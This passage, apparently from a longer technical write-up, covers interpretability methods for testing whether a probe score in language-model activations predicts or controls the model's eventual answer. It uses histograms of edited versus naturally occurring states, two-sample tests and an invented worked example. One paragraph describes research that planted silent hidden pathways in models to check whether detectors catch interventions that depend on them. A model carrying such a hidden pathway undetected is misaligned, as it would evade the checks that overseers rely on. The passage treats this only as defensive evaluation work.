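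Shi and colleagues used the network to edit existing activations, though it could also generate them from pure noise. It runs an activation part of the way back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forwards again under a description of the new one. On a test of personas, this method had the strongest effect in all three models, scoring 78 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 55 for the next best method. On truthfulness, other methods did better in two of the three models. Shi and colleagues did not test long texts or multi-step reasoning, which a committor measurement would involve.

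One could obtain a sampler for histograms by replacing the written description with the probe score. This is untested, but training data would be plentiful because every natural activation has a score. Given the score $q^*$, the network would produce as many activations as the experimenter wanted, and a small covariance-corrected edit could remove any remaining error in the score. If the network had learned the distribution well, the activations would include both groups in the split example, which the other edits merge into one.

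The experimenter would still have to insert each activation into some text. A prefix has only one natural activation at its last token, so a sampler given the whole prefix could only return that activation. A sampler given less, perhaps only the question and the token position, could produce activations with a score of $q^*$, but they would belong to other pieces of reasoning. The covariance-corrected edit has the same limitation. An experimenter could extend its formula to the keys and values stored for earlier tokens by regressing those on the score as well, but the words of the prefix would stay the same.

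## Checking edited states against harvested ones and choosing between them

Harvested and edited states at the same $q^*$ test different claims, and a coordinate can pass either test and fail the other. A narrow histogram from harvested states supports the predictive claim that the coordinate is enough to predict the committor among states the model reaches by itself. If edited states give a narrow histogram, that supports the causal claim that setting the coordinate to $q^*$ determines the committor, whatever its value was before the edit.

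### Predicting an outcome and controlling it

In the two-variable example with the correlation raised to 0.99, $x$ predicts the committor without controlling it. Harvested states at $x = 0$ have nearly equal committors, but setting $x$ to 0 in other states leaves their committors unchanged.

For the opposite case, take a small network that Grant and colleagues describe. It computes the score

$$h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

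and its decision depends on the sign, with a positive score meaning "yes" here. In natural states $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the two cancel. Let $h_2$ be the candidate coordinate, with $q^* = 3$. Harvested states with $h_2 = 3$ also have $h_1 = 3$, so $h_3$ and $h_4$ decide the answer, and the histogram has peaks at 0 and 1 if both answers occur. Setting $h_2$ to 3 in the state $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, however, lowers its score from 1 to $-1$. If all the base states have similarly small values, every edited state gives "no", and the histogram is a single peak at 0. The coordinate controls the outcome but predicts nothing about natural states.

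Similar mismatches occur in language models. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers. A direction that promotes refusal words had more influence on refusals but separated the questions with an AUROC of only about 0.7. In a test of output format, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code marks. The hallucination result is only an analogy for a committor test, because the detector identified invented places and did not predict whether the model would refuse.

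Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from a discriminant probe to the mean difference. They matched the directions on side effects, measured as the average change in next-token probabilities on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe in each of three models steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, so the size of the mismatch between probing and steering depends on the concept.

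A broad histogram from edited states therefore has at least two explanations. The coordinate may have little influence on the outcome, or the edit may have produced states that misrepresent the coordinate. An experimenter needs both edited and harvested states, and some controls, to tell these explanations apart.

### Making the two sets comparable

The edited and harvested sets should use the same prompts, layer, token position, $q^*$, sampling temperature and length limit. The harvested states come from independent runs. The base states come from other runs on the same questions, in the same proportions and at the same positions, but are chosen without regard to $q$.

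Each edited state should receive the exact coordinate of one harvested state, not $q^*$ itself. The band then adds the same spread to both histograms, and a classifier cannot identify edited states by a score of exactly $q^*$.

Estimating the committor of every base state before the edit, with perhaps ten continuations each, is worthwhile because it shows which way each state was heading. The estimates also provide the matched sample that ignores $q$, which the harvested histogram should clearly improve on.

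To catch errors in the code, the experimenter can pass some harvested states through the editing procedure with a change of zero. Their committors should stay the same apart from sampling noise. This check would reveal a missing token or badly restored keys and values. The experimenter can also log how often the editing code runs, to catch an edit that stays switched on during generation.

The experimenter also needs to fix the pass mark in advance. Sadeghi and Becker counted a direction as better only if it beat the mean difference by 10%, so they recorded a failure when the largest gain for truthfulness was 9.6%. For a histogram test, the experimenter might require a harvested spread below 0.15 and treat the two sets as equivalent if their spreads differ by less than 0.05.

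### Comparing the activations

A classifier can test whether edited activations look like harvested ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure: label the two sets, train a classifier on part of the data, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, accuracy on $n$ test states has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of $1/(4n)$. With 200 test states the standard deviation is 0.035, so an accuracy above about 56% would be significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is $1/2 + \gamma$, the chance of detecting the difference at significance level $\alpha$ is approximately

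$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \gamma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 200 test states, this is 89% if the true accuracy is 60%, but only 41% if it is 55%.

Classifier tests require setting data aside, which is a drawback when harvested states are scarce. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives this as a reason not to use them on small data sets, and adds that counting right and wrong answers reduces the tests' statistical power. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest replacing the count with a continuous measure of the classifier's error.

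A linear classifier would largely miss the distortion in the two-variable example. At $x = 0$, harvested and edited states both have an average $y$ of 0 and differ only in the spread of $y$, which is 0.44 for harvested states and 1 for edited ones. A classifier that relies on a difference in averages would do no better than chance, and the best single cut-off on $y$ is right about 60% of the time. The best possible rule labels a state as edited if $y$ is more than 0.62 from zero, and is right 69% of the time. In a real activation, $y$ would be one direction among thousands, and a flexible classifier trained on a few hundred states would probably not find it.

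Splitting the edited states makes the problem easier. Those whose base states had negative $x$ have an average $y$ of $-0.72$, which a linear classifier can detect. The experimenter can also predict where to look. *Steering Awareness* (2025) treats the detection of a steering vector as a statistical test under a normal model, in which a known shift calls for a test of one number per activation. Here the regression slopes $g$ from the covariance-corrected edit supply the expected shift. For a base state with score $s$, the shortest edit differs from the corrected one by

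$$(c - s)\left(g - \frac{w}{|w|^2}\right)$$

In the two-variable example this vector points exactly along $y$. Comparing the two sets along this single direction avoids searching through thousands of others.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the natural mean in standard deviations, allowing for correlations:

$$D^2 = (h - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ should describe harvested states at $q^*$, but 200 states are too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix in 4,000 dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker had the same problem with their probes and added a multiple of the identity matrix to the estimate. The size of that multiple determines how much a deviation counts in directions where the sample hardly varies, so it can change the answer.

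Even with a perfect covariance matrix, $D^2$ can miss edited states. If activations are normal, $D^2$ averages about 4,000 for natural states, with a standard deviation of 89. Displacing an activation by four standard deviations in one direction adds only 16. The plain edit in the two-variable example would raise the average $D^2$ by 4.3, but the difference between the averages of two sets of 200 states has a standard error of about 9. $D^2$ also misses differences that don't affect means or covariances, such as the abnormal growth that Finlayson and colleagues found in artificial activations.

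Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of image models, counts an edited state as degraded if its distance to the nearest natural state exceeds 99% of the nearest-neighbour distances among natural states. In thousands of dimensions, this rule can also miss a small shift in one direction. Two independent activations with 4,000 uncorrelated numbers of unit variance are about 89 units apart, give or take 1, and a displacement of four units in one direction typically adds only 0.1. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the dilution is milder but still present. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, show that the power of distance-based tests falls polynomially with dimension. *Interpoint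 Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019) shows that some of these tests can lose all useful power when each number has the same distribution in both sets, even if the correlations differ. Such tests could miss an edit that combines ordinary values in an unusual way.

A small distance can even be misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a pronoun task, these interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did, so nearest-neighbour distance identified them with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

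Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later unit to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their natural ranges, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, which is encouraging for edits. But it also caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept every unit in range. The check also covers only one decision, whereas a committor depends on hundreds of later tokens.

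All these comparisons ignore the text, so a vector can look natural and still contradict it. Some of these mismatches would be exposed if the classifier also received the unedited activation from the previous token. Comparing the committors is a more direct test.

### Comparing the histograms

The experimenter corrects each histogram for sampling noise with the formula given earlier, then uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the corrected spreads. Each repeat draws 200 states with replacement from each set, keeps each state's full count of "yes" answers, and recalculates both spreads and their difference. The middle 95% of the differences from 2,000 repeats gives an interval. Resampling individual continuations would make the interval too narrow, because the 10,000 continuations come from only 200 states and are not independent. If several states share a question, the experimenter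 should resample whole questions, as Sadeghi and Becker did with the answers to each question.

Distributions with the same spread can have different shapes, so the comparison should also include the means and the shares of states near 0 and 1. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* summarises each corrected histogram with a beta distribution. A beta distribution cannot have both a peak in the middle and clusters at both ends, which is the pattern to expect if an edit works on some states and fails on others.

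### Four controls

Grouping the edited states by whether their base states had committors below or above 0.5 shows how much of the original lean survives. If the two groups have the same average committor after the edit, the edit has removed the lean. If the averages still differ, something in the activation or the text has preserved it. Two equal groups with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ add $(m_1 - m_2)^2/4$ to the variance of the histogram. The order of the averages could also reverse, with former "no" states now favouring "yes", which would suggest that the edit does more than move the coordinate to the middle.

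If a plot of committor spread against edit length shows the spread falling towards the harvested value as the edits get shorter, the long edits are probably distorting the histogram. The plot cannot show whether the cause is the length of the edits or the texts they start from. The length of the shortest edit is proportional to the distance between the base score and $q^*$, so the longest edits usually start from the most decided texts.

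To test the effect of an edit's length alone, the experimenter displaces harvested states by the same lengths as the edits without changing their coordinate. For a linear probe, this means moving them at right angles to $w$. If their committors spread out, an edit of that length can distort the histogram even when the coordinate doesn't change. Undecided states may be especially sensitive to such displacements. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed three models in a random direction, "I don't know" answers rose by 7, 9 and 1 percentage points on questions where the models had given inconsistent wrong answers. Stronger random pushes also affected these questions far more than those with consistent wrong answers.

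Random directions can also be too weak a test. In the output-format experiment by Galeone and colleagues, none of 100 random directions removed the code marks, while the correct direction removed them all with a change of only 0.6% of the activation's length. A stricter test moves each state along the difference between two other harvested activations with equal scores. For a linear probe, this difference is at right angles to $w$, and it follows directions in which natural activations vary.

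The last control exchanges whole activations between harvested states with equal coordinates. The idea comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a network. If an explanation implies that two inputs are equivalent at some point in the network, swapping their activations there should leave the behaviour unchanged. Redwood Research prefers such swaps to replacing activations with zeros or averages, because those replacements take the model off-distribution and remove natural variation.

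In a histogram test, each exchanged state has the text of one harvested state, $i$, and the activation of another, $j$, preferably from the same question. A regression separates their effects:

$$\hat p_{ij} = a + \beta_{\text{text}}\,\hat p_i + \beta_{\text{vec}}\,\hat p_j$$

A large $\beta_{\text{vec}}$ means that the activation carries information about the outcome that the coordinate leaves out. A large $\beta_{\text{text}}$ means that the text and its stored activations carry that information. If the exchanged states have a wider spread than the originals, the mismatch between vector and text is itself disruptive, even though both are natural. Sampling noise in $\hat p_i$ and $\hat p_j$ shrinks both slopes by roughly the factor $\sigma^2/\sigma_H^2$, so the experimenter should divide the slopes by this factor. If the coordinate is perfect, there is no variation to explain, and the exchange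 should change nothing.

### A worked example

The following data are invented. An experimenter collects 200 harvested states and 200 base states, makes one shortest edit to each base state, and runs ten continuations from each unedited base state and 50 from every other state. At 400 tokens per continuation, the four main sets in the table take 16 million tokens and the base states take 0.8 million. Finding the harvested states would take another 33 million tokens at the yield of the earlier two-hump example with a half-width of 0.1.

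| Set | Mean committor | Width of histogram | Corrected spread | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base states before editing | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Harvested | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Edited | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Harvested, then displaced | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| Harvested, with activations exchanged | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 to 0.15 |

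The harvested states meet the 0.15 limit on spread, though the upper end of the interval only just does. They are far less spread out than the base states, so the score summarises most of the natural variation. The edited histogram is about as wide as a flat one, and the experimenter would have rejected the coordinate on that evidence alone. The edited and harvested spreads differ by 0.16, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.19, well beyond the margin of 0.05.

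A linear classifier distinguishes the full set of edited activations from the harvested ones with 53% accuracy, which is consistent with chance. For activations edited from the "no" side alone, accuracy is 67%. The edits therefore leave some trace of the original lean in the activations, but this does not show that the trace affects the answer.

The split by base state is more informative. Before the edit, the two halves had average committors of 0.08 and 0.92. The edit moved these averages to 0.26 and 0.74, less than halfway to 0.5. The remaining gap accounts for about two thirds of the variance among edited states.

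Spread also rises with edit length, from 0.15 in the shortest third to 0.28 in the middle third and 0.40 in the longest. Displacing harvested states by the same lengths hardly changes their spread, so length alone does not explain the trend. The spread for the shortest edits is compatible with the harvested result, but with only 67 states its interval runs from 0.11 to 0.18.

In the exchange, the fitted slopes are 0.71 for the text and 0.06 for the activation. Divided by the noise factor of 0.79, they become 0.90 and 0.08, and the second is within about one standard error of zero. Most of what the score leaves out is therefore in the text and its stored activations. A covariance-corrected edit would change only the activation, so it would probably help little. This inference extends from undecided texts to decided ones, and the experimenter could check it by inserting harvested activations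 into the base texts. If the averages stay near 0.26 and 0.74, the text is the cause.

The score passes as a predictor at this $q^*$, for these questions and this token position, but setting it once at this layer does not determine the answer, so it fails as a control. The wide histogram from the edited states should not count against the score as a predictor. If the exchanged committors had followed the activation instead, the next step would have been to repeat the test with corrected edits.

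### What to disclose and which states to use

A published test should give the prompts, model, layer, token position, sampling settings and rule for reading the final answer, along with $q^*$, the width of the band and the number of runs searched. If states were selected by estimated committor, as in *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism*, it should also give the source of the estimates. If they came from trial runs of each configuration instead of from the coordinate, the histogram would peak near one half for almost any coordinate.

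For edited states, the report should include the formula, the units in which the edit is shortest, the source of the base states and the distribution of edit lengths. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), for example, reports three measures for each steering strength. At the lowest strength, the steered vectors were 3% longer than the originals, had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with them, and differed from them by 15% of the originals' length. At the highest strength, the figures were 16%, 0.896 and 50%. These measures describe the distance from the base state, so the edited states still need to be compared with harvested states at $q^*$. Grant and colleagues also recommend testing whether an intervention's effect depends on context, which here could mean reporting results for each question.

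The most useful data to publish are the counts of "yes", "no" and unfinished continuations for every state, because others can use them to recalculate the spreads and intervals. The report should also state the numerical precision and hardware, since several of Liu and Chen's AUROCs changed by up to 0.21 when they reran one configuration on a different graphics processor. Claims should not go beyond what a histogram measures. *What Rate Theories Compute* points out that a peak near one half does not determine how often trajectories cross back, so it cannot show that a model settles permanently on an answer at $q^*$.

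The choice between harvested and edited states depends on how easily the model reaches $q^*$ and on the results of the controls. If harvesting at $q^*$ is impractical, the experimenter can validate an edit at a nearby value where natural states are more common, though the edit may behave differently at $q^*$.

| Situation | Choice | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches $q^*$ often enough to supply a few hundred independent states | Harvest alone | A predictive claim about the stated prompts |
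| States at $q^*$ are rare, but separate biased chains agree on the distribution of committors | Biased harvesting, with weights | The same predictive claim, with wider intervals |
| Some natural states lie close to $q^*$, short edits match a small harvested set, and displacement changes little | Short edits from nearby states | A provisional predictive claim, and a causal claim about small changes |
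| Exchanged committors follow the activation, and corrected edits match harvested states at $q^*$ or a nearby value | Corrected edits | A predictive claim that depends on the correction, and a causal claim about the corrected edit |
| No harvested states are available for comparison, or edited states keep their original lean | No conclusion about prediction from the edited states | At most, a causal claim about the particular edit |
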